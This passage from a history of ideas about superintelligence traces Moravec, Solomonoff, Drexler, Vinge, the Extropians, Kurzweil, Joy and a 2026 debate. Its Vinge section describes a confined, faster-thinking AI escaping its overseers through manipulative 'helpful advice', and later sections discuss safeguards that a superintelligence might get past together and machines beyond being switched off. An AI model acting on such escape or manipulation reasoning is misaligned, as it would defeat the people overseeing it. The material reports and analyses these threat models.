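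Other researchers had mixed feelings about Moravec's book. In *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986), John McCarthy, Moravec's former adviser and another founder of AI, recommended that Harvard University Press publish the book, although he found only some of its ideas convincing. Platt reports that the physicist Roger Penrose twice used the word "horrific" about Moravec's ideas. Vinge said that Moravec was beyond the "wildest extremes" of other technological optimists, and added that he meant this as praise.

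### Weizenbaum's objection

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thought such ideas did harm whether or not the machines were ever built. He was known for ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist. McCarthy attacked his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, in a review, taking it to say that computers could never reason as powerfully as people. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) denied this and repeated that he saw no way to put a limit on a computer's intelligence.

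Weizenbaum argued that a computer's intelligence would always be alien in some human matters, because a computer does not learn about the world by living a human life. He concluded that people should keep certain tasks away from computers, however well the computers performed them. His main example was psychotherapy. McCarthy saw no objection to a program that cured its patients. Weizenbaum replied that lobotomy also "cures" some disorders but harms the patient, and that treatment by a machine would teach patients to see themselves as objects. Just Tech's summary of his book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, describes the underlying distinction as one between deciding, which is calculation and can be programmed, and choosing, which takes judgment.

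Weizenbaum later made the argument directly against Moravec and Minsky, in a conversation with the German media scholar Bernhard Pörksen some time after 1998. Pörksen writes in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* that Weizenbaum saw little point in debating whether superior machines were feasible, and expected them only in the distant future, if at all. He worried more about the idea, already spreading, that a person is *nothing more than* a machine for processing information. He thought the comparison useful in science but objected to treating it as a complete description, because people who did so might find the end of humanity bearable. He took no comfort in the failures of AI either, because he thought anyone who did was still judging human worth by comparison with machines.

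Weizenbaum compared the effect of this language to that of Nazi propaganda, which called Jews vermin and so made it easier to murder them. Platt reports that he considered *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Weizenbaum was born to Jewish parents in Berlin and fled Germany in 1936, and he told Pörksen that his own history drew him to the comparison. The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who proposed no violence and wanted robots to keep people in comfort. But Weizenbaum had noticed an important step in Moravec's reasoning, one that Moravec assumed more than he argued for: if a person is only a pattern of information, nothing of value is lost when a machine carries on the pattern.

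Weizenbaum never claimed that machines would fail, so progress in AI cannot refute his objection. That also limits the objection's use. He told Pörksen that people did not have to fear becoming the pets of superior robots, so he had little advice for anyone who thought such robots were a few decades away.

### Moravec's estimate of when the hardware would be ready

Moravec tried to calculate how far away they were. He needed to know how much computing the brain does, and he started with the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Biologists understood it well, and roboticists had written programs that did a similar job. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, gave the calculation in this form:

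1. The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each one signals an edge or a movement in one patch of the image.
2. The retina processes about ten images per second, which makes ten million detections per second.
3. A robot vision program needs about 100 computer instructions for each detection. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second).
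4. The brain has about 100,000 times the volume of the retina, so matching the brain takes about 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions per second.

Moravec estimated the date by extrapolating the falling price of computing. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec (1999) noted that an Apple laptop that cost $1,600 in 1999 managed more than 500 MIPS. Eighteen doublings would take such a machine past 100 million MIPS. That would happen in about 2026 if power doubled every eighteen months, as it had in the 1980s, or in about 2017 if it doubled every twelve months, the pace he saw in the late 1990s. He predicted that cheap machines would have that much power in the 2020s and that home computers would have it before 2030. The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred, but he did not expect anyone to use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when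 "inexpensive original-model humans" were plentiful.

The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is the last one, scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he recalled that in *Mind Children* he had scaled by the number of neurons and got 10 trillion instructions per second. He later scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate tenfold. Scaling by the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, would give only one trillion. Both methods also assume that the rest of the brain computes about as efficiently as the retina, and nobody knew whether it did.

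If computing power doubles every eighteen months, a hundredfold error like this one shifts the date by only ten years. A minority at the 1992 workshop suspected a ten-billionfold gap between computers and the brain. At the same pace, even that gap would close in about fifty years, by the early 2040s.

Moravec checked his estimate for the human brain against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue did the work of a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, one thirtieth of the estimate, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. This is weak support, because nobody had measured how efficiently Kasparov's brain played chess, and Moravec would presumably have found a tenth or a hundredth plausible too.

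Moravec had revised his forecast several times. In the early 1970s he put the brain at a trillion operations per second and thought an Apollo-scale project could match that in ten years. By the end of the decade he expected a supercomputer with enough power to take another twenty years. For *Mind Children* he plotted the past cost of computing and predicted a $10,000 machine with enough power by about 2020 or 2030. His forecasts became more stable once he stopped counting on a large government project and relied on the commercial price of computers.

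All these dates are for hardware. They are also dates for intelligent machines only if computing power sets the pace of progress. Moravec stated this assumption openly in his next book, writing that the arrival of intelligent machines "is paced by the growth of computing power" (Moravec 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*). McCarthy, by contrast, thought that the computers of the 1970s were already fast enough and that the field needed new theory, which he joked would take two Newtons and three Einsteins.

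Moravec defended his view with the history of AI research. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but the machines available to AI researchers stayed at about 1 MIPS, because budgets shrank and more groups shared the money. He compared 1 MIPS to the brainpower of an insect. After 1990, the power available to each AI program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998. During those years, programs learned to transcribe speech and robots drove long distances on roads. He also observed that programs on faster machines relied less on hand-written rules and more on learning from examples, because they had more settings than any programmer could adjust.

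This is good evidence that slow computers had held AI back, especially in vision and movement, but it does not show that fast computers would be enough. Moravec expected a delay between the hardware and the finished mind. He thought cheap computers would be powerful enough before 2030, but he told Platt that robots would match people by 2040, and in 1999 he wrote that they would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

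### Solomonoff's model of self-accelerating research

Ray Solomonoff, who worked on the mathematics of how machines can learn from evidence, thought the main bottleneck was theory rather than hardware. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), he wrote that a general theory of problem solving might take anywhere from one year to fifty. Machines that could improve themselves and read English might follow within five or ten years. He expected a machine to match a human in fields such as mathematics and science a few years after that. About ten years later, there would be enough copies to equal all the world's creative computer scientists, whom he estimated at several thousand at most.

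Solomonoff was most interested in what would happen once artificial scientists joined human ones. The work of human scientists had been halving the cost of computing about every four years. He reasoned that adding an equal number of artificial scientists would shorten the halving time to two years. The cheaper computing would then pay for more artificial scientists, who would make it cheaper still.

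The arithmetic works as it does for Good's chain of machines. If the first doubling of computing power takes two years, and each doubling also doubles the speed of research, an unlimited number of doublings takes 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4 years. This total again assumes that each doubling is no harder than the last, and the table shows how much harder the work can become before the total is no longer finite.

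| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the last | Years taken by successive doublings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 ... | Unlimited growth within 4 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 2, 1.5, 1.13, 0.84 ... | Unlimited growth within 8 years |
| Twice as much | 2, 2, 2, 2 ... | A steady doubling every 2 years |
| Three times as much | 2, 3, 4.5, 6.75 ... | Slower and slower growth |

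Solomonoff's own model is continuous and includes money. He let *c* stand for the size of the research community, human and artificial, with the human community counted as 1. He let *x* stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, and *R* for the rate of spending on artificial scientists. The model has two equations:

- d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*: the community grows in proportion to the money spent and to what each dollar buys.
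- d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*: the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the size of the community. He set *A* at 0.1733, which gives a halving of cost every four years when *c* is 1.

Together they give d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*. Once the community is large, doubling its size makes it grow about four times as fast, because of the squared term, and *c* becomes infinite at a definite date. Solomonoff estimated that ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 billion in 1985 and $100 million forty years later. If people then spent $10 million a year on them, *c* would become infinite about eleven years after that, around 2036. Spending ten times as much would cut the wait to less than five years, and a tenth as much would extend it to more than twenty-one.

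Solomonoff did not believe the infinity his equations produced. In science, he wrote, such results usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid, and he expected growth by a factor of at least a hundred instead. He identified the critical assumption as computing continuing to get exponentially cheaper. It had done so only because engineers kept finding new technologies, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. For technologies not yet discovered, he said, "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

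The second equation reflects that faith, because it implies that a given amount of research always lowers the price of computing by the same percentage, however cheap it already is. If each doubling of *x* takes twice as much research as the one before, *Ac* becomes *Ac*/*x*, and the infinity disappears. With the same spending, the community and its computing power then end up doubling about every five years. That would still be fast, but people could see it coming. The model also leaves out the time needed to run experiments and build factories, which would slow growth further. On the other hand, Solomonoff thought a machine twice as large might be much more than twice as productive, because its parts can share everything they know, while human scientists have to talk.

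He feared that people would not be able to absorb what the machines discovered, and did not discuss machines taking over. Relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear weapons, lasers and computers had arrived over a century, and a research community a hundred times larger might produce as much in one year. People had handled nuclear energy badly even with decades to think about it. He hoped that the machines would explain each new technology and predict its effects, and wrote that people would be foolish to use any technology they could not understand. But he noted that a public prediction can make itself false by changing what people do, and that a person can easily bias the answer by the way they frame a question.

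### Drexler's molecular machines and bounded services

Solomonoff imagined a research community that produces cheaper computers, and Eric Drexler asked what such a community could build if it could put every atom where it wanted. His *Engines of Creation* (1986), for which Minsky wrote the foreword, described "assemblers", molecular machines that would make almost anything from atoms, including copies of themselves. In a 1994 essay, Minsky estimated how fast such machines could work. If an assembler took a week to copy itself, thirty doublings would produce a billion of them in less than a year. A million construction machines, each making a thousand parts per second, could build a device with as many parts as a brain in about a quarter of an hour.

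Drexler connected assemblers with AI through automated engineering. He treated technical and social skill as separate achievements, because a program can be good at designing machines without understanding people or holding a conversation. Design programs would help engineers develop assemblers, and assemblers would build faster computers for the design programs. This version of Good's intelligence explosion requires a machine that excels at engineering, but not one that surpasses people at everything.

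According to Vinge, Drexler agreed that superhuman intelligence would come soon and would threaten the human position. But Drexler thought people could contain it with built-in rules or physical confinement, then examine its results and use them safely. Vinge described this as Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution".

Drexler later questioned whether superintelligence had to be a single mind. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report for Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, he proposed that it could instead consist of "comprehensive AI services". Each service would do a bounded task, such as translating a text or designing a circuit, and one of these tasks would be developing new services. AI research could then speed itself up as Good and Solomonoff had imagined, but the improvement would happen across many systems rather than inside one agent with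 its own plans. Drexler acknowledged that people could build dangerous agents, but he thought they could get the benefits without doing so, and that powerful services could help people guard against such agents.

Drexler's proposal continues his 1986 position, since in both people receive results from a system with limited freedom to act. It also faces Vinge's objection to the earlier version. If a system that pursues broad goals by itself earns more than a set of bounded services, competition will push people to build it. The proposal shows that a system can have superhuman ability without a will of its own, but it does not settle whether companies and governments will keep the two apart.

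### Vinge's singularity

Vinge presented his essay at a symposium sponsored by NASA in March 1993. He saw four ways in which technology might produce greater-than-human intelligence:

- Engineers might build a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, might "wake up" as a single superhuman being.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
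- Biologists might find ways to improve the human brain.

The first three depend largely on better hardware, and Vinge, like Moravec, based his forecast mainly on the steady improvement of hardware. He gave specific dates, 2005 to 2030, because Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had spent thirty years promising results within the next thirty. If he was wrong, Vinge expected that engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complicated design of computers and that progress in hardware would begin to level off in the early 2000s.

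Vinge explained the speed of the change by comparing people with animals. Animals adapt mostly through natural selection, which tests each change in the real world. People can try things out in their heads, and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that machines able to run such simulations at much higher speeds would leave people behind as people had left animals behind. He complained that Good had not followed his own idea to its most disturbing conclusion, that an ultraintelligent machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits.

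Vinge began his case against Drexler's confinement proposal by asking readers to imagine being locked in a house, with only a limited connection to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. One week for the masters would be about 19,000 years for the prisoner. Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually think of some "helpful advice" that led to freedom as a side effect. He called a mind like the prisoner's, which is faster than an ordinary person's but no wiser, "weakly superhuman". A "strongly superhuman" mind would think in ways that speed alone could never produce. He suggested that a dog's mind running at high speed might never arrive at a single human insight.

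The thought experiment is persuasive if the prisoner gives advice that its masters have to judge for themselves, but less so if they accept only answers they can check, such as a mathematical proof that a simple program can verify. A prisoner who knows little about its masters may also not discover how to manipulate them, even with extra time to think. But each restriction makes the prisoner less useful. Vinge's second argument was that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than an unrestricted one, so competitors would choose the dangerous version. This argument is stronger because it applies even if confinement works.

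If people could neither prevent nor confine the new minds, Vinge thought the outcome might be "pretty bad". He considered other possibilities more frightening than extinction. Superhuman minds would still use minds of roughly human ability as components of larger systems. Some of these might only process signals. Others might be quite like people, but so devoted to a single task that doctors of his day would have put them in a mental hospital. He found some hope in a rule he remembered from Good, though he could not trace where Good had published it: "Treat your inferiors as you would be treated by your superiors." He admitted that most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what the stronger party gains from following it.

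Vinge thought people could still influence how the singularity began, so he recommended more work on what he called intelligence amplification. He wanted researchers to recognise that networks and better links between people and computers might also lead to superhuman intelligence, probably more easily than AI, though he did not want AI funding cut. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind, so extending human beings should be simpler than working out what they are and then building machines to match. He suggested letting teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments, and building nerve connections for stroke patients, who would benefit from even 100 bits per second. He thought the internet was progressing fastest of all and might bring on the singularity first.

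Vinge had hoped to show that amplifying human intelligence was also safer, but he acknowledged that he had failed. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that millions of years of evolution had made people rivals, and that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an enhanced human. Amplification appealed to him mainly because it would let people take part in what happens, but it would also give them great power, which people are known to misuse.

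Vinge also doubted that the people who took part would remain themselves. A mind that lives for thousands of years without growing would repeat itself like a tape loop, while one that keeps growing may feel little sympathy for the person it used to be. Minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves would not have clear boundaries. Minsky had treated the gradual change from person to machine as a reason to stop worrying about replacement, but Vinge thought that even in the best case the change would contradict some of people's deepest beliefs about what they are.

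## The Extropians, Ray Kurzweil and Bill Joy: progress or restraint, 1988 to 2005

Vinge feared that people who merged with machines might stop being themselves, but the Extropians looked forward to becoming something else. In 1988 the philosopher Max More helped found the magazine *Extropy*, which grew into the Extropy Institute. More defined extropy as the extent of a system's intelligence, information, order, vitality and capacity for improvement, and an Extropian as anyone who wanted to increase it.

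### Unlimited growth and no central planner

More (1998) set out seven principles in *The Extropian Principles*. The first was perpetual progress, without an upper limit, and the others included optimism, reason, self-direction and an open society. Extropians wanted greater intelligence, an indefinite lifespan and expansion into space, and they believed no shortage of resources would stop them. They regarded humans as a transitional stage between animals and "posthumans". Self-direction meant that each person should decide whether and how to change.

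The Extropians' politics were close to libertarian. The Observer (1995) traced their views to the novelist Ayn Rand and the economist Friedrich Hayek, and reported that Extropians had their own handshake and often took new names, as More, born Max O'Connor, had done. More told the Ottawa Citizen (1995) that private ownership of the air might help protect it. He explained that Extropians cared about the environment more for their own sake than for their grandchildren's, because they planned to live in it for a long time.

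A 1996 version of the principles included "spontaneous order", the idea that good social arrangements grow out of many voluntary decisions without anyone planning them. In October 1998 More replaced it with "open society", which allows strict hierarchies as long as people are free to leave them. He still rejected "coercive central control by self-proclaimed experts" because, he argued, no group of experts can understand an economy made up of people as complicated as themselves. He preferred many experiments at once, so that people could copy the successes and abandon the failures.

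This is a good argument as long as failures stay small. If one laboratory's mistake killed everybody, nobody would be left to learn from it. Max More favoured "careful and cautious development of powerful technologies", but the principles contain no way to restrain a careless developer.

### How the mailing list argued about AI

The Extropians' mailing list began in 1991. Its members included Hanson, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Drexler, as well as Anders Sandberg, a Swedish computational neuroscientist who wrote about the physical limits of planet-sized computers, and Natasha Vita-More, an artist and designer married to More. Subscribers agreed to keep the early discussions private, and nobody can release them without permission from everyone involved. The public archives begin in 1996, so the list's first five years are known mainly from people's memories.

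The best-documented argument took place in September 1998, when Hanson (1998) collected comments on Vinge's forecast in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* and opened a two-week debate on the list. Max More had no doubt that human-level AI would come, but he doubted that drastically superintelligent minds would follow immediately. He noted that most people had the opposite reaction to Vinge, accepting the jump to superintelligence but doubting that AI would ever reach the human level.

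In *Human AI to superhuman* (1998), Yudkowsky quoted More's doubt and answered with the idea of a "Transcend Point", beyond which each gain in a program's intelligence lets it improve its own code enough to produce the next gain. Hanson asked what evidence supported such fast growth. Yudkowsky (1998), who had not built the program, replied, "I designed the thing and this is how I think it will work".

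Subscribers also argued about whether AI researchers were on humanity's side. In July 1999 one complained that Moravec, Minsky and others admired on the list did not have people's interests at heart. Yudkowsky asked to be counted among them, since he had openly declared that his first allegiance was "not to humanity".

Others, such as Eugene Leitl, were more worried. In 2000 he endorsed a complaint that AI enthusiasts had repeatedly embarrassed themselves with overconfident forecasts. But Leitl (2001) thought that AI might arrive explosively, and before uploading. He thought hardware was improving faster than people could write software for it, which left more and more computing power idle, and an AI that learned to use it might improve very suddenly. He therefore wanted to make people less vulnerable first. A longer wait would leave more idle hardware, so his worry did not depend on AI coming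 soon.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Ray Kurzweil, who had invented a machine that read printed text aloud to blind people, offered a forecast based on a century of data, which the list lacked. He began studying trends in the 1970s because he thought most inventions fail through bad timing. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) plotted how many calculations per second $1,000 bought, after inflation, on 49 famous calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The vertical axis was logarithmic, so steady exponential growth would have produced a straight line, but the line curved upwards. Computing power per dollar had doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and about every year by 2001.

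He explained the curve by feedback. Engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so each generation speeds up work on the next. His model makes two assumptions:

- Computing power per dollar is proportional to *W*, the world's knowledge of how to build computers.
- *W* grows at a rate proportional to the computing power in use.

Together they make *W* grow in proportion to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then added that spending on computers also rises exponentially. This makes the growth rate rise exponentially too, a pattern he called double exponential growth. The simplified formula he printed contains an error and gives slower growth, but his assumptions do imply the result. The table shows values calculated from the curve he fitted to the data.

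| Year | Calculations per second for $1,000 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 0.00001 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | About 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 2.5 billion | 1.2 years |
| 2023 | About 10¹⁶ | 0.9 years |
| 2049 | About 10²⁶ | 0.7 years |

The conclusion depends mostly on the second assumption, which means that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, however much engineers already know. Solomonoff's model had used a similar assumption, but he had distrusted the result.

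Kurzweil knew that no single technology improves forever. Each one follows an S-shaped curve, improving slowly at first, then rapidly, then levelling off as it nears its physical limits. He expected Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, to end by 2019. But he counted chips as the fifth technology on his chart, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Each time one approached its limits, engineers had moved to another, and the overall curve had continued. He thought the sixth would be three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes.

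### How the curve led to 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection. This gives 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, two hundred times Moravec's figure. By 2005 he had lowered his estimate to 10¹⁶ and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by 2020.

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) argued that hardware was not enough, and that researchers would find the software by studying the brain. Brain scanners were doubling their resolution every year, and scientists already had working models of about two dozen brain regions. He expected effective models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s and, a few years later, machines that could match people at everything. He bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine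 from a person by conversation alone.

The later date came from comparing machines with all of humanity. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the calculation from the book:

1. Ten billion human brains at 10¹⁶ calculations per second each make 10²⁶ in total.
2. By the early 2030s $1,000 will buy at least 10¹⁷ calculations per second, and the world will spend $1 trillion a year on computing. Each year's new machines will therefore equal all human brains together.
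3. By the mid-2040s $1,000 will buy 10²⁶, so each year's new machines will exceed all human brains by a factor of a billion.
4. Kurzweil judged that the change in the early 2030s would not yet be profound enough to count as the singularity, and that the later one would. He set the date at 2045.

Going from 10¹⁷ to 10²⁶ takes about thirty doublings. At one doubling a year, that would continue until the early 2060s, so reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 requires the doubling to keep getting faster.

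AI Impacts could not see why a billionfold advantage over the whole human race should mark the singularity when equality with it would already be disruptive. Kurzweil also never compared the pace of brain research with the pace of hardware. He showed that both were speeding up, but they could still reach their goals decades apart. This gap is more serious because it also affects his 2029 forecast. As with Moravec's forecast, a wrong estimate of the brain's computing power matters much less.

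Kurzweil kept both dates in his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*. According to the publisher's description, he predicts that AI will surpass human intelligence by the end of the 2020s and that people will connect their brains directly to it by 2045.

### Objections to the data and to their importance

Critics have accused Kurzweil of choosing data that fit. The 49 machines were famous ones, and a computer often becomes famous because it is ahead of its time, so the chart may show the progress of exceptional machines better than that of computing in general. Nobody doubts that computers became enormously cheaper, so the broad trend is hardly threatened, but the slight upward bend is less certain, and the date of 2045 depends on it. Kurzweil also changed what he was counting. From 2000 onwards, his curve assumes a simpler kind of calculation, suited to imitating neurons. He estimated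 that this kind was at least a hundred times cheaper and that the change moved his forecasts about six years earlier.

The objection is stronger against the other half of his theory. Kurzweil claimed that the rate of major innovation doubles every ten years, so that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of 2000. This claim depends on someone's judgment of which innovations are major. The biologist P. Z. Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked events to fit his curve, and that recent events look more numerous because people remember more of them. Kurzweil had tried to avoid picking the events himself by combining fifteen lists compiled by other people, but those people also lived in the present, so their lists could still favor recent events. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) notes that he treats the trend as proof that the singularity is inevitable.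 Four successful changes of technology are a reason to expect a fifth, but not proof that it will happen.

The economist John Quiggin accepted the trend in computing but doubted that it mattered as much as Kurzweil thought. In a 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, republished in *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026), he argued that people who worked with computers felt that everything was speeding up, while progress elsewhere had become very slow. The book had taken six weeks to reach him in Australia, about as long as a steamship would have taken to bring one to his great-grandfather. He also noted that Americans spent more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and that biotechnology had recently produced nothing comparable to penicillin or the contraceptive pill. Advocates of the singularity replied that slow cars would not matter once people could upload themselves and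 travel at the speed of light. Quiggin found this unconvincing because it used one forecast to excuse the lack of evidence for another.

When he republished the review, Quiggin said its discussion of demand elasticity was the part most relevant to current arguments about AI and economic growth. Elasticity measures how much more people buy when a price falls. If the price of computing halves every year and people respond by buying twice as much each year, their spending stays the same. If they buy only one and a half times as much, their spending falls by a quarter each year. After ten years they have nearly sixty times as much computing but spend about 6 per cent of what they used to, and computing has become a trivial part of the economy. Kurzweil's curve looks the same in both cases, because it shows only how much computing a dollar buys. A machine that could do any human job would have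 a great many valuable uses, so this objection is strongest for the years before one exists.

### Merging with the machines

Kurzweil did not expect people to keep control of superintelligent machines in the ordinary sense. In 2001 he wrote that progress would "literally get out of our control" and dispel the illusion that people could pull the plug. He still expected the machines to serve unenhanced humans, because satisfying those humans would take only a trivial part of the machines' intelligence. This does not explain why the machines would want to serve them.

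Kurzweil's main answer was that people would merge with the machines and so have no rival species to fear. In questions and answers on *The Singularity Is Near*, he described robots the size of blood cells that would enter the brain through its capillaries, connect it to computers and add to its intelligence. However, he also wrote that the machine part would double in ability every year while the biological part stayed the same. If the two parts started out equal, the machine part would be about a thousand times more capable after ten years. A person's aims might then depend almost entirely on how engineers had designed that part, so engineers would still have to give a machine good goals.

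It is also unclear whether the original person would survive the merger. Kurzweil imagined that somebody copied his brain into a computer while he slept, then told him that the old brain was no longer needed. He would object, because the copy might be a fine person, but he would still be lying there. Yet replacing his neurons a few at a time, which seems harmless at every step, would produce the same result, with the machine running and the old brain gone. Minsky had relied on gradual replacement to move people safely into machines. Kurzweil saw that it might amount to a slow death, but he pointed out that the body already replaces its own particles constantly.

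Kurzweil worried more about the near future, especially about terrorists designing a virus. He proposed that the United States launch a programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project to respond quickly to new diseases. He had no comparable plan for hostile superintelligence. In the 2005 book he wrote that no purely technical safeguard would work, because a greater intelligence could always get around it. He thought the best protection was to spread liberty and tolerance in society now, so that the machines would absorb them. Joy reported that Kurzweil gave humanity a "better than even chance" of surviving and admitted that people had always accused him of optimism.

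### Joy's case for giving up dangerous research

Bill Joy's alarm began with Kurzweil. In the autumn of 1998 he heard Kurzweil argue with Searle in a hotel bar and came away with part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. One passage described people gradually letting machines make their decisions, until switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". Joy learned only on the next page that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber. Kaczynski's bombs had killed three people and badly injured a friend of Joy's. Joy considered him criminally insane but thought the reasoning had some merit.

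Joy's own argument concerned genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics together. Building a nuclear weapon had required rare materials and closely guarded information, so for a long time only governments could do it. The new technologies would require little more than knowledge. Their products could also copy themselves, so one robot or microbe could become millions, whereas a bomb explodes only once. A small group or a careless laboratory might therefore do as much damage as a nuclear power.

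Joy considered and rejected several defences. Drexler had proposed a shield of tiny machines that would act as an immune system for the planet, but Joy feared that it might attack the biosphere, as a faulty immune system attacks the body. Colonising space would leave most people behind, and the colonists might take the danger with them. He saw relinquishment as the only option left. His model was the American renunciation of biological weapons, which he noted had led to international conventions in 1972 and 1993. He wanted inspections, an oath for scientists like the one doctors take, and whistleblowers willing to report violations.

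The ban on biological weapons is a weaker precedent than Joy suggested. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Joy conceded that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would be harder to police, because companies wanted them for ordinary products.

The premise of self-replication also applies less well to robots than to microbes. A microbe needs only food to reproduce, while a robot needs mines, factories and power stations. Joy thought it "only a small step" from an intelligent robot to a robot species, but did not explain how that step would happen. He knew from his own work that programs copy themselves easily, but he regarded this as a nuisance that could at worst bring down a network. He did not consider that a self-copying program might be intelligent.

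### Kurzweil, More and Lanier reply

Kurzweil offered the computer virus as a test case. This self-replicating program had not existed a few decades earlier, and some people had expected it to destroy computer networks. Programmers had developed defences, and he put the damage at less than a tenth of 1 per cent of the benefit from computers. He admitted that computer viruses do not kill, but thought that people would respond far more vigorously to a deadly threat. That may be true, but programmers usually write a defence after a virus has appeared, and there might not be time to write one against a lethal replicator. Kurzweil supported a design that could help prevent this, the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle's proposal for machines that cannot copy themselves without instructions from a secure central computer.

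In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, More accused Joy of not reading the people he criticised, though More himself misreported the conversation in the bar, replacing Searle with Moravec. More believed that six billion people would never agree to give up such useful technologies, and that a partial ban would disarm only the responsible. He wanted open societies to develop the technologies faster, to have the best defences. This reasoning encourages a race if several countries each consider themselves the responsible one.

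More's moral argument was about ageing. He called death from old age the "serial extinction of humanity" and said people tolerate it only because it happens to one person at a time. He argued that holding back medicine and AI would prolong it. He also found mere survival inadequate and said relinquishment would not necessarily be right even if it improved humanity's chances, so Joy could not have persuaded him by answering only the practical objections.

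In 2004 More turned these views into a general rule, the proactionary principle, as an alternative to the precautionary principle, which in its strict form forbids a new technology until somebody shows that it is safe. More wanted decision-makers to weigh the harm from a ban as carefully as the harm from the technology, rely on science rather than public alarm, keep restrictions in proportion to the likely harm, and give great weight to the freedom to innovate. The rule works well for a new drug, whose benefits and side effects doctors can measure in trials, but it gives less guidance about superintelligence, because researchers can't measure the risk of human extinction that way.

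Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist who had pioneered virtual reality, disagreed with both sides in *One Half of a Manifesto* (2000). He thought that Kurzweil's curves left out software, which was getting slower and more bloated as hardware improved, and that bad software would prevent both the utopia and the catastrophe. He argued that the real danger was the belief that people are merely computers, because those who held it would design worse software and lower their own standards to make machines look clever. His view of people resembled Weizenbaum's, but his argument about software was a prediction that better software could refute. He later told the journalist David Kushner that the singularity was "a new religion" (*When Humans & Machines Merge*).

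### The Extropians meet again in 2026

On 9 January 2026, More, Vita-More, Sandberg and Yudkowsky debated AI online. Mindplex's *An extropian festival* (2026), written by a transhumanist who openly sided against Yudkowsky, compares the event to a revival of the old mailing list.

More repeated his argument from 2000. He said that everyone alive is dying of old age and AI might save them, so not building it is also a risk. The strength of this argument depends on the odds of each outcome. Somebody who thinks superintelligence would probably cure ageing and is unlikely to kill anyone should want it soon. Yudkowsky expected it to kill everyone, including the people More hoped to save.

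They also disagreed about what counts as safe enough. Yudkowsky's opponents defended the "Swiss cheese" model, in which several imperfect safeguards cover one another's holes. If five safeguards each stop nine failures out of ten, and they fail independently, only one failure in 100,000 gets through. But a superintelligent machine might look for a way past all of them at once, and their failures would then no longer be independent. The model is therefore more convincing for accidents and for AI systems of limited ability than for a machine cleverer than the safeguards' designers.

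Yudkowsky wanted a treaty under which the United States and China would be ready to bomb data centres in countries that broke it. He said he would count the policy a success if humanity survived, even if it led to a conventional war. This sharply conflicted with the Extropian principles of 1998, which rejected coercive central control. Other participants preferred what they called a technological immune system, with vaccines against engineered diseases and AI programs to defend people against other AI programs. Drexler had proposed something similar forty years earlier, and Joy had rejected the idea.

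Much of the argument would have been familiar in 1998, but AI was now built differently. On the old list, Yudkowsky had defended his forecast by saying that he had designed the AI himself. In 2026 he argued that nobody understands how large language models work inside, because developers train them instead of designing them in detail. He argued that a superintelligence built this way would inevitably lead to human extinction, and he now regarded his own Friendly AI project as a failure. Some of the others hoped that today's models would help people build a transparent successor that reasons like a scientist. Mindplex's writer agreed with them on almost everything else but doubted this, arguing that any sufficiently complex mind, including a human one, must be partly opaque.

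## Eliezer Yudkowsky: from hastening superintelligence to calling for a halt, 1996 to 2026

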